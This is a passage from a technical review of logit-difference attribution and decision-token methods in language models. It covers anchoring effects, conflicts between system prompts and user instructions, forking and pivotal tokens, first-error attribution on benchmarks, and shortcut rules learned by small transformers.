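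The logit difference between two of the nine options cannot capture the whole effect, since an irrelevant 49 might also make 40 more likely. Owusu and colleagues therefore checked whether larger changes in the logit difference went with larger shifts in the model's average estimate. The correlations ranged from 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B with high numbers to 0.18 for its instruction-following version. In the latter case, the parts of the model that explain the logit difference may explain little of the anchoring. The test also cannot distinguish a pull towards a quantity from simple matching between a number in the prompt and an identical option, because both would raise the same letter's logit.

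To find the responsible parts, the researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between two heads or MLPs, which avoids a separate run for every connection. To check a set of top-ranked connections, they ran the control prompt with that set at its normal values and everything else at its values from the prompt with the number.

They then calculated recovery, the share of the lost logit difference that the set restored, for sets ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averaged it over the range of sizes. The best ranking of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the equivalent ranking of whole heads and MLPs scored 0.60 to 0.71. These averages overstate how well small sets do, because most of the range consists of large sets. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.92 with low numbers, but its top 5% of connections recovered only 0.41.

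Low and high numbers affected the model mostly through the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% were the same for both, and a set found with one kind of number worked almost as well for the other. Sets transferred less reliably between versions of a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% for low numbers recovered 0.92 of the difference, but the top 5% from the instruction-following version recovered only 0.29. An attribution made before further training may therefore identify the wrong connections afterwards.

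The effect also depended on the number of options. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 66% of the questions showed the expected pull from both low and high numbers when there were nine options, but only 2% did when there were two. Owusu and colleagues did not test free-form estimates, where a model may reason before it gives a number.

### Conflicting instructions

Developers often give a model rules in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message and is supposed to take priority over it. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles contradictions between the two, such as when the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Other prompts put both demands in the user's message and presented one as what a majority does and the other as what a minority does.

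Here the two candidates are instructions rather than tokens. Zeng took the first token that the model predicted and calculated how much all the heads together added to its logit by reading each instruction. With C₁ for the instruction that should have priority and C₂ for its rival, the measure is

share of the first instruction = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

The system prompt's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of conflicts, while the majority's share was at least as large as the minority's in 71.0%. This fits earlier observations that models often ignore system prompts but readily follow social cues. In 25.6% of system-user conflicts, the two shares had opposite signs, which Zeng interprets as evidence that the model had detected the contradiction.

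The shares can mislead when the two contributions have opposite signs. Suppose that reading the system prompt lowers the chosen token's logit by 3 and reading the user's message raises it by 1. The total is −2, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system prompt appears to have done the most to favor the token, although it lowered the token's logit. Comparing C₁ and C₂ directly avoids this problem.

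Another problem is the lack of a contrast token. A reply of any length can begin with "The", so attributing that token's logit may have little to do with how many sentences follow. Even a more informative first token may not match the answer the model then writes. The method is better suited to a conflict between English and French, because the first word usually belongs to one language.

Zeng also tried to strengthen the system prompt by adding a vector to the model's internal values. The vector was the average difference between majority–minority conflicts and system–user conflicts. On a question about China's capital, it shortened the reply whether the request for brevity came from the system prompt or the user. On another prompt, it made the model repeat the word "like" regardless of where the request came from. A random vector of the same length also sometimes shortened replies. Zeng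 ran only a few case studies, and the vector did not come from the attribution scores, so its failure to favour the system prompt is weak evidence about those scores.

### Using the split to change which instruction wins

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) test the attribution by intervening on the model in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. Their method, V-Steer, again starts from the first predicted token, but it compares how much the system prompt's instruction and the conflicting, lower-priority instruction contribute through each head. In the heads where the lower-priority instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the information copied from the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and the information copied from the lower-priority instruction by 0.25.

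A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so its direct contributions change by the same factors if the attention weights stay fixed. A selected head that added 0.2 from the system prompt and 0.8 from the user's message would now add 0.7 and 0.2. Raising the attention weights would be less precise, because they must sum to one and a change at one position affects the others.

On controlled conflicts, V-Steer increased how often Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the system prompt, from between 4% and 18% of cases to between 70% and 92%. When a sentence was added telling the model it must always obey the constraint, the rate was at most 32%, and which heads favoured the user barely changed.

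This large effect only partly confirms the attribution. When Zeng and colleagues made the same edit in every head of Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was slightly higher than with the selected heads, at 83.9% compared with 83.5% in one setting and 81.2% compared with 79.8% in another. Choosing heads by attribution mainly reduced side effects. The model produced repetitive text in 0.02% of its outputs, compared with 0.29% when they edited all heads. Editing the selected heads is enough to change the outcome, but the experiment does not show that only those heads can change it.

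The edit also does not depend on which instruction deserves priority, because the user of the method marks the two passages. Zeng and colleagues reversed the edit on prompts that contrasted a chief executive's demands with an intern's. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the executive in 14.9% of cases instead of 42.1%.

Results were weaker on a broader benchmark that includes conversation history and the outputs of software tools, where Llama-3.1-8B's overall score rose from 11.4% to 38.3%. When the instructions agreed, its average score fell by 2 points, and its scores on two safety tasks fell by about 8. A cruder version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, including the question. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%.

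### Points against described pain or pleasure

Bianco and Shiller studied how Gemma-2-9B-it chooses a digit when an instruction conflicts with a described consequence. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and was told to maximise its points, which equalled the number chosen. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring a feeling of pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Choosing 3 therefore follows the instruction, while choosing 2 gives up a point because of the description. Bianco and Shiller draw no conclusion about whether the model experiences anything.

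In sampled answers, the model almost never chose 3 when the prompt attached pain to it, and often chose 2 when the prompt attached pleasure to it. The average logit difference was 1.25 in favour of 2, which corresponds to odds of about 3.5 to 1. The sign shows that the description outweighed the points, but it doesn't separate the effect of pain from that of pleasure, because both favour 2.

A simple classifier could perfectly separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts using the model's earliest layers. But the prompts contain different words, and the classifier's success does not show that the model uses the distinction to choose. To test this, Bianco and Shiller calculated the direction from the average pain prompt to the average pleasure prompt and pushed the final position along it at layer 15. The strongest push towards pleasure raised the difference by 0.94, and the strongest push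 towards pain lowered it by 1.56. Small pushes did almost nothing, and at layer 13 the effect reversed. As a check, they applied an equally strong push along the direction that separates the two digits in the unembedding, which moved the difference by 50 or more.

Pushing towards pain made the model favour 3, the digit that the prompts linked to pain. If a stronger pain signal made the model avoid the painful option, the push would have had the opposite effect.

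Replacement gave even less support. When they overwrote the residual stream at that point with the average for pain prompts or for pleasure prompts, the logit difference stayed at 1.25. Removing only the pain–pleasure direction lowered it by 0.125. The most sensitive place they found was the output of the attention heads in layer 14, where the strongest pushes changed the logit difference by about 2 in each direction. No single head accounted for the effect. All the prompts followed one template. The study covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the parts that determine the choice may lie in the other 26.

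## Finding the token where a long answer is decided, 2024 to 2026

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to answer with its next token, so the researchers knew where to read the logits. In ordinary use, a model may begin with "Sure" or explain its reasoning before it answers. The logits at the first position may have little to do with the answer, and those at the answer itself may only reflect a choice the model made many tokens earlier.

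### First-token scores and written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option favored at the first token differs from the one the model chooses in its written response. They gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and recorded which option letter had the highest probability at the first position. Then they let each model write its response and used a classifier to identify the option it had chosen. The table shows the results on MMLU with a prompt that asked for only a single letter.

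| Model | Questions on which the two differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

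The two accuracy scores for Mistral v0.1 are less than a point apart, but the answers behind them differ on 15% of questions. Attribution explains one answer at a time, so on those questions it would explain an answer the model did not give.

On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch between first-token scores and written answers reached 66.2% for Llama2-7b-Chat. Refusals caused much of it, but far from all. Telling a model to start its answer with a letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it. A sample question ending in "Answer: C" usually led to a larger mismatch than that instruction did. With that sample, the first-token scores of Llama2-70b-Chat favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

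Later work supports the warning about first-token scores. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers change less than first-token scores when the prompt changes, except in a Mistral model whose written and first-token answers matched. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that the first token can be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. For example, "A possible answer could be C" begins with "A" used as an article.

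Experimenters can also create the problem themselves. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about text and images. In one condition, the prompt ends with "Let me think step by step." and the experimenters score the option letters at the next position. An explanation would start there, so the letters' scores may not match the answer the model would reach after writing one.

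Reading the logits at the end of a response has the opposite drawback, because the model may have already written its conclusion. In *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma2-9B whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. The model wrote that he is a fictional character, that fictional characters cannot book flights, and that he therefore cannot book one, then answered "no". The researchers used activation patching to find the five heads with the largest direct effect on a token, then repeated the search from the two earlier tokens those heads attended to most. This led from "no" to "cannot", then to "fictional" and "Harry Potter". An attribution of "no" against "yes" would find heads that attend to "cannot", which mostly explains how the model restates its conclusion.

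### Close choices and decisive ones

A position where two tokens have nearly equal logits may not be where the answer is decided, as an invented example shows. Someone tells a model "x = 3. x = 7." and asks for x + 1. The model writes "So we use the latest value, 7, and the answer is 8." At each of three positions, an experimenter inserts either the token the model wrote or the most likely alternative, lets the model continue many times, and counts how often the final answer is 8.

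| Target and contrast tokens | Logit difference | Odds | Ends with 8 after target | Ends with 8 after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" and "Thus" | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 93% | 93% |
| "latest" and "first" | 3.0 | 20 to 1 | 98% | 2% |
| "8" and "4" | 9.0 | 8,100 to 1 | 100% | 0% |

The model is almost equally likely to write "So" or "Thus", and the choice doesn't affect the answer. It is much more likely to write "latest" than "first", but "first" would have changed nearly every answer. Replacing 8 with 4 also changes the answer, but the text before that point already leads to 7. The decision position is therefore at "latest".

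A model can also strongly prefer one token even when the choice barely affects its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and measured how often they then answered correctly. Gemma4-31B-it gives almost all its probability to a single first token, yet its accuracy was nearly the same with the alternatives. In one base model with weaker preferences, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. Measuring a token's effect on the answer therefore requires generating continuations, because the logit difference only measures how strongly the model prefers the token.

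### Substituting a token and continuing

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, turned this test into a systematic search. They call a token a forking token if exchanging it for a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. Their procedure needs only the model's output and token probabilities:

1. Generate one response and record the likeliest tokens at every position.
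2. At each position, take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
3. Insert each one after the original text up to that point, and let the model finish the response 30 times.
4. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Compare the answers between tokens, and between one position and the next.

The chance of a given final answer at a position is an average over the possible next tokens:

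P(answer) = Σ p(token) × P(answer after token)

In the invented example, the chance of answering 8 is 0.953 × 0.98 + 0.047 × 0.02, or about 93%, just before "latest". A statistical model then tests for abrupt changes in these chances across the response.

Bigelow and colleagues studied GPT-3.5. The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney, and she was also the most likely outcome for the first 34 tokens. Then the model wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and almost all continuations from there gave her as the answer. On a physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the first digit of "9.8". It had given 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%, a logit difference of only 0.62. Some forks were less obvious. In a problem about electricity costs, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis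 after "weekly consumption".

The researchers also asked how likely an ordinary sampled response is to avoid every alternative token that would strongly shift the final answer. With two possible answers, their threshold for a strong shift is about 42 percentage points. The size of the threshold matters because 30 continuations give only rough estimates.

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average chance of avoiding every strong shift |
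|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k (mathematics, free answer) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story to one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

The columns measure different things, so the coin-flip row is not contradictory. The first column follows the response the model wrote, in which the likely answer never changed abruptly. The second also includes the alternatives it did not write. In the invented example, writing "latest" raises the chance of 8 only from 93% to 98%, so a search along the response would probably miss that position. It stands out only after someone tries "first" instead.

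The method required about a million tokens of continuations for each response, so the researchers used only 30 questions per task. They also studied only one model, which wrote much shorter solutions than reasoning models do.

### Searching for changes in the chance of success

When a task has a known correct answer, a cheaper search can follow the chance of success. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes such a procedure, called pivotal token search:

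1. Let the model continue many times from the start and from the end of a stretch of its solution, and compare how often it succeeds.
2. If the success rates differ by more than a chosen threshold, cut the stretch in half and test each half.
3. Continue until the stretches are single tokens, and keep the tokens that change the success rate by more than the threshold.

If one token in a 1,000-token solution causes the whole change in the success rate, repeated halving finds it with about ten further estimates instead of nearly a thousand. However, the search can skip a stretch in which one token lowers the rate and another restores it. It would also find almost no change in the invented solution, because the rate rises by only five points at "latest". If the model had written "first" instead, the rate would fall from 93% to 2%, and the search would find that token easily.

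Microsoft used the results as training data. Each example contains a question, part of a solution, and two possible next tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The two tokens are also a natural target and contrast for an attribution.

### High entropy and the problem of synonyms

Entropy requires no continuations, because it comes directly from the probabilities at one position:

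entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Researchers often use high entropy as a sign that a model is at a decision point.

Synonyms are the main weakness of this approach. If "So" and "Thus" were the only candidates at their position in the invented example, the entropy there would be 0.69, compared with only 0.19 at the choice between "latest" and "first". Ranking positions by entropy would therefore put the harmless choice first. Bigelow and colleagues likewise expected most of the likely substitutions to change only a text's wording. Adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning would help, but it is often impossible to tell whether two tokens mean the same thing before seeing what follows them.

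The words at forks can still roughly show a model's habits. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether two numbers in company reports state the same fact. When they trained it on written explanations and then rewarded correct answers, its forking tokens were closely related to the task. When they used rewards alone, the forking tokens were mostly connectors such as "but" and "because". Since "because" could introduce a reason for either verdict, the list of words alone does not show where the model decides.

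### Comparing a base model with a reasoning model

A second model can help to separate important uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, with the larger reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The small model wrote solutions to mathematics problems. At every position, the researchers calculated

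disagreement = −Σ p_base(v) × log p_reasoning(v)

The score is high when the base model gives substantial probability to tokens that the reasoning model gives low probability. Disagreement was concentrated at a few positions. The 1% of positions with the highest scores in each solution tended to fall early, most often about a twentieth of the way through.

To test whether these positions matter, Shen and colleagues let the reasoning model write single tokens:

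1. Set a threshold from the highest scores on a separate set of problems.
2. At each step, check whether the disagreement exceeds this threshold and is also well above its recent average.
3. If so, let the reasoning model choose that one token. Otherwise, let the base model choose.
4. Return control to the base model for the next token and check again.

The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

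| Method | Tokens from Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base alone | 0% | 13.0% |
| Takeover at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| Takeover at the start only | 25% | 25.7% |
| Takeover at high disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Takeover at high disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |
| Reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 100% | 78.1% |

Choosing the positions by disagreement clearly helps, since letting the stronger model write 4% of the tokens at those positions did more than letting it write 25% at random or early positions. The approach also worked with a pair of Llama models, but the stronger model had to write about 20% of the tokens to close most of the gap.

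The experiment is weaker evidence about any single token. Replacing 4% of a 1,000-token solution means 40 replacements, and the base model might need many of them together. The stronger model is also much larger, so some of its tokens could supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

Shen and colleagues report that positions with high disagreement overlap strongly with positions where the base model has high entropy. They take this to mean that the two models disagree at difficult decisions. But part of the overlap is automatic, because their disagreement score equals the base model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two models. A choice between synonyms can therefore raise the score even if both models give the synonyms the same probabilities.

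Differences in style are another possible source of false alarms. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that reasoning models and ordinary models differ mostly on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These words can still matter. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the reasoning model inserted "Wait", the base model then reread an ambiguous sentence, and the solution was correct. Replacing such a word and generating the rest of the answer again would show whether it mattered in a given case.

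### The first token that names the choice

When the possible answers form a short list, a simpler method is to find where the model names one of them. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, study simulated shoppers who choose between brands. They define the pivot token as the first token that unambiguously settles the choice among the listed options. One response might begin "I would choose to buy Pampers", while another to the same prompt might begin "Based on the information provided, I would choose Huggies." The position therefore has to be found separately in each response:

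1. Generate a response and find the pivot token.
2. Read the probabilities of all the listed options at that position.
3. Rescale them to sum to one.
4. Repeat with new responses and average the results.

Sun and Zhang prove that this average approaches the same values as counting the choices in many responses, provided the model samples directly from its probabilities. The average needs far fewer responses, and in their pricing experiment it reached sufficient accuracy with as little as a twentieth of the computation.

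In one example, a price cut raises the probability of Pampers from 1% to 49%. The logit difference between the brands rises by 4.6, but under greedy decoding the model still picks Huggies. A rise from 49% to 51% switches the model's choice to Pampers but moves the logit difference by only 0.08.

The pivot token is where the choice appears in the text, which may be well after the choice was decided. If a response first praises one brand's overnight nappies, the brand name that follows may already be almost certain. Averaging over many responses corrects for this in estimates of how often the model picks each brand, but not in explanations of why it picked one.

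### A medical code as a series of decisions

Diagnosis codes offer an unusually clear set of decision positions, because Qwen3-14B writes them one character at a time and each character narrows the choice further. Saha Roy treats every character except the full stop as its own decision, with its own margin over all the rivals. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **The first letter**, which indicates a broad area of medicine (2,064 cases in 100 responses)
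- **A later character**, which narrows the choice within that area (7,688 cases)
- **A separating character**, where the code departs from a similar one that the model named earlier, such as the 9 in N18.9 after N18.1 (3,855 cases)

For each kind, he looked for attention heads that support the model's choice. Some heads matter almost everywhere, so he measured their effects in ordinary prose, using random letters as targets, and subtracted those effects. He then either removed the top eight of the model's 1,600 heads or copied their outputs into a run on another patient's notes, at a position where the model had written a different character.

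| Decision | Share of margin lost when the eight heads are removed | Share restored in another patient's notes |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 62% | 67% |
| Later character | 78% | 48% |
| Separating character | 63% | 69% |

Eight random heads had almost no effect in either test. One head ranked top for all three decisions, but others were specialised. A head that helps with separating characters places a third of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, and blocking this attention removed the head's effect. An attribution for the first letter would therefore miss some of the heads that choose the last digit.

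Saha Roy also tested whether the first letter was decided before the model wrote it. He cut the response short at earlier positions and added a few words that forced the model to name a code. For 36% of first letters, the model became able to give the right letter during the reasoning after the previous code, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. This depended on attention heads in the middle layers, and the top eight did not overlap with the top eight heads that act when the model writes the letter.

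Being able to force an answer out early does not necessarily mean the model has decided on it. When Saha Roy disabled the top 16 middle-layer heads before the forced answer, the forced margin fell sharply. When he disabled them at the same place but kept the rest of the original text, the margin at the written letter fell only 23% as much. The later heads could apparently recompute the letter from the text. The words between the two positions may therefore have carried the choice, so the test does not identify a single moment of decision.

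The model's codes matched the official ones poorly, with an F1 score of 0.168 out of 1. The heads account for what the model writes, whether or not the code is right. The first mention of a similar code was a rejected alternative in only 35% of the cases Saha Roy checked, and most of the others were lists. Many separating characters therefore do not show the model weighing two diagnoses against each other.

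### Attribution at the first error

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of these ideas on standard benchmarks. They collected wrong answers and tried to explain each one through a single pair of tokens. The wrong answers in instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus) came from Qwen3-0.6B. Those in GAIA2, where a model uses simulated apps and the text averages about 12,000 tokens, came from Qwen3-4B.

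For each failure, they chose the pair as follows:

1. Four other language models each identify the earliest token at which the response goes wrong. Where at least two agree, human annotators check the result. This is the target token.
2. The researchers look through the failing model's ten likeliest tokens at that position for a better alternative, and then through those of a larger model in the same family. If neither list has one, they choose a token by hand.
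3. They insert this contrast token and continue. They keep the pair only if the response returns to a correct course.
4. They also require the target token's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1.

The last condition removes choices that rounding could reverse, since changing the number format can shift logit differences by about 0.5. A difference of 1 or more also means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

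Few failures passed all the conditions.

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable pairs | No valid contrast token | No clear first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% | 0% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% | 5% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% | 6.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% | 43.3% |

Most of the other excluded responses never ended or had logit differences that were too small. The published percentages do not add up exactly, but outside programming the most common reason for exclusion was clearly the lack of a valid contrast token. The results therefore describe a minority of failures, chosen because changing one token could repair them.

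The models also located the first error less precisely than the method requires. On the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, at least two of the four models picked the same token in only 56% to 74% of cases. Agreement to within three tokens was 87% to 89%, but a logit difference measured two tokens from the error may reflect a different choice.

For each pair, Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to trace the logit difference back to the preceding tokens, including those the model had written. A positive score means the token favoured the error, and a negative score means it favoured the correction. When these scores did not explain the error, the researchers drew a graph of how influence moved between positions and layers.

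In IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the token scores alone revealed a plausible cause in most of the usable cases. Most often, the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. For example, one prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt reduced the preference for the comma in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

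In other cases, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. One programming task was to find the even digits between a and b, whichever was larger. The model began its loop with "range(a" instead of "range(min". The text "(a" earlier in the prompt received a high score, which suggests that the model was partly copying the start of the function. Of 20 IFEval cases, 14 involved only too little weight on relevant tokens, one involved only too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and five involved both.

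These labels depend on what a person thinks should have mattered. Two annotators initially agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases. After they discussed their definitions, they agreed on 83% of the programming cases they labelled.

In one case, a prompt told the model to repeat a request "word for word" and then answer, with each suggested name in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", copying the prompt's next instruction, when it should have opened the brackets. The logit difference was 5.25. The token scores contained strong influences on both sides, and the graph added the layers at which their balance changed. The influence of the brackets exceeded that of "First" at layer 16, but additions at layers 18, 20 and 23 then made the influence of the word "First" in the prompt larger again.

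Mathematics was the exception, because many errors remained unexplained even with the graphs. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit. The value is about 1.415, so it should have chosen 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that neuron-level attribution might help, because their graphs add up everything at a position into one score. In another mathematics case, almost all the influence came from the marker at the start of the text and very little from the reasoning.

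To check the token scores, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one in each of 60 failures until the error was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a similar method that treats attention weights as constants, and 3.7 with a simple gradient score. The first two methods succeeded in every case, and the gradient score succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

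This supports the rankings, but it is a lenient test of an explanation. The researchers counted a success when the model stopped preferring the wrong token, even if it then preferred another wrong one. They also did not report how many random tokens would have had the same effect. To find out whether a prompt change repairs the answer, they would need to continue the response and check the result.

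The study also followed the same token pairs in other models. On the IFEval cases, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B usually moved towards the correct token, and the instructions in the prompt counted more strongly against the error. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the preference for early errors shrank over training, and attribution changed most early on. The selection alone should produce some of this improvement. The researchers chose pairs where one model, or one early version, strongly preferred the wrong token, so almost any other model or version would prefer it less.

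### Answers without a single deciding token

Some answers may have no decision position. If someone asks for at most 100 words and the model writes 130, no single word is the mistake, and replacing any one would hardly change the length. A long calculation can also fail gradually. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of avoiding every error is only 36%, although no step is especially risky. Bigelow and colleagues found this kind of slow build-up in many responses, alongside sharper forks.

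Tan and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures because they could not find a token that put the response back on course. This fits the objection, but small models may also be unable to finish the task after a correction, and the published figures do not separate these explanations. Tan and colleagues propose extending the method to phrases or whole steps for errors that accumulate.

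In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that decide an answer. They studied written reasoning about mathematics problems, mainly from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence, they cut the text off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They then took the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original and compared their final answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. Comparing meanings instead of words mostly avoids treating a synonym as a different choice.

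A few sentences had a much larger effect than the rest. They tended to propose a plan or reconsider an earlier step, while sentences that did calculations usually had less effect. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was likely to multiply five digits by four and answer 20. It then proposed converting the number to decimal as a check, and this sentence greatly raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. The calculation that followed was necessary, but the model was likely to do it once it had chosen that plan.

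These findings partly address the objection, because a response without one decisive token can still have a decisive sentence. They do not show that every response has a decisive sentence. Resampling can also give a low score to a sentence that the model relied on, if the model would have made the same point a little later without it.

Logit attribution is harder to apply to a decisive sentence than to a decisive token. One could compare the summed log-probabilities of two sentences, such as a plan to convert the number and a plan to multiply. But each plan can be worded in many ways, so the difference would also reflect how likely the model was to choose those particular words.

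## When an attribution can identify the rule, 2025 to 2026

Suppose a model reads "x = 3. x = 3. x = 7. The value of x is" and answers 7. A head that copies the 7 is again compatible with more than one rule, because the model may be choosing the latest value or the least frequent one. Changing the second assignment to "x = 7" separates these rules, because the latest value is still 7 but the least frequent is now 3.

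| Rule | x = 3, x = 3, x = 7 | x = 3, x = 7, x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 7 | 7 |
| Rarest value | 7 | 3 |
| Most frequent value | 3 | 7 |
| First value | 3 | 3 |

Like the misleading nouns in the early grammar tests, the edit changes what a rival rule predicts but leaves the correct answer at 7. However, it tests only the rivals that someone has thought of. The rule "take the number nearest the question" also predicts 7 before and after the edit, so a different edit is needed to rule it out.

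### Seventy-five models with the same accuracy

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, applied this edit to models they had trained themselves, so they knew nothing in the training data separated the two rules. Each training document had 45 to 55 statements giving values to invented properties, followed by a question about one property, whose latest value was always the right answer. Older values appeared several times and the latest value only once, so "latest" and "rarest" picked the same answer in every document.

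They varied the number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the typical number of statements between the last update and the question (2, 3, 5, 8 or 16). For each of the 25 combinations, they trained three transformers with 26 million parameters, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate on new documents.

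The edit keeps the earliest copy of the old value and rewrites all the others as the current value, which swaps how often the two occur. The length of the document, the position of the answer and the right answer stay the same. The measure is the change in the log-odds of the old value against the current one:

m = log p(old value) − log p(current value)

Δ = m(edited document) − m(original document)

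Here m is a logit difference with the old value as the target token. If Δ is positive, making the old value rare moved the model towards it, as the rarest-value rule predicts. If Δ is negative, the model favours values that occur more often. Δ would be zero for a model that used only recency. In an invented example, m is −6.0 before the edit and −4.5 after it, so Δ is +1.5. The model still answers with the current value, but rarity somewhat influences its output.

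As a control, Liao and Liang made the same swap for a property the question did not ask about. The log-odds moved by at most 0.015, so changing tokens doesn't by itself disturb the models.

The table shows the share of 400 test documents on which Δ was positive, averaged over all models with the same number of copies.

| Copies of the old value | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with positive Δ | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

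On average, models trained with more repetition had a stronger tendency to discount repeated values, at least up to 12 copies. But in 13 of the 25 settings, the share differed by more than 0.3 across the three seeds. The largest gap was 0.879, in a setting with three copies and a typical distance of eight statements, where the three models scored 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977.

Chance variation among the test documents gives a standard error of about 0.025, which is much too small to explain this. A researcher who had trained only the lowest-scoring model would conclude with great confidence that such data teaches a preference for frequent values, while one who had trained only the highest-scoring model would conclude the opposite. Training a second model might reveal the problem, but testing more documents would not.

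Liao and Liang explain that training doesn't favor either rule because the two make identical predictions on every training document. The result depends on incidental details such as the model's seed. It also depends on the training schedule, since doubling its length moved the share by up to 0.55.

The result weakens claims about which rule a kind of data teaches. It does less to weaken claims about one finished model, because that model does respond to the edit, whatever the cause. The edited documents are also unlike anything in training, where the right value never appeared more than once before the question. The models agree on familiar documents but differ in how they extend what they learned to unfamiliar ones. In ordinary text the two rules must sometimes give different answers, so training on it would provide some signal favoring one of them. The study includes no comparison models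 trained on such text.

### Attribution before the mechanism forms

Early in training, many of the models could not look up the property in the question. Some instead copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. Every statement takes four tokens, so this shortcut works whenever the last update is at that distance. If three distances are equally likely, the shortcut is right at most a third of the time. Two models in a side experiment never got past this stage and finished with an accuracy of 0.325.

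Liao and Liang also measured Δ just before each model learned to retrieve values. In 32 of the 75 runs, Δ was positive on fewer than a fifth of the documents, the opposite of the pattern in most of the finished models. A separate test showed that these models could not yet match a property to its earlier values, so they can't have been comparing how often those values occurred, even though their Δ looked like a preference for frequent ones.

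Waiting until retrieval works is only a partial safeguard. One model could retrieve values by step 5,000, but its share of positive Δ was still only 0.34 at step 10,000, then 0.86 by step 12,000. Accuracy was perfect throughout, and the training loss did not reflect this change.

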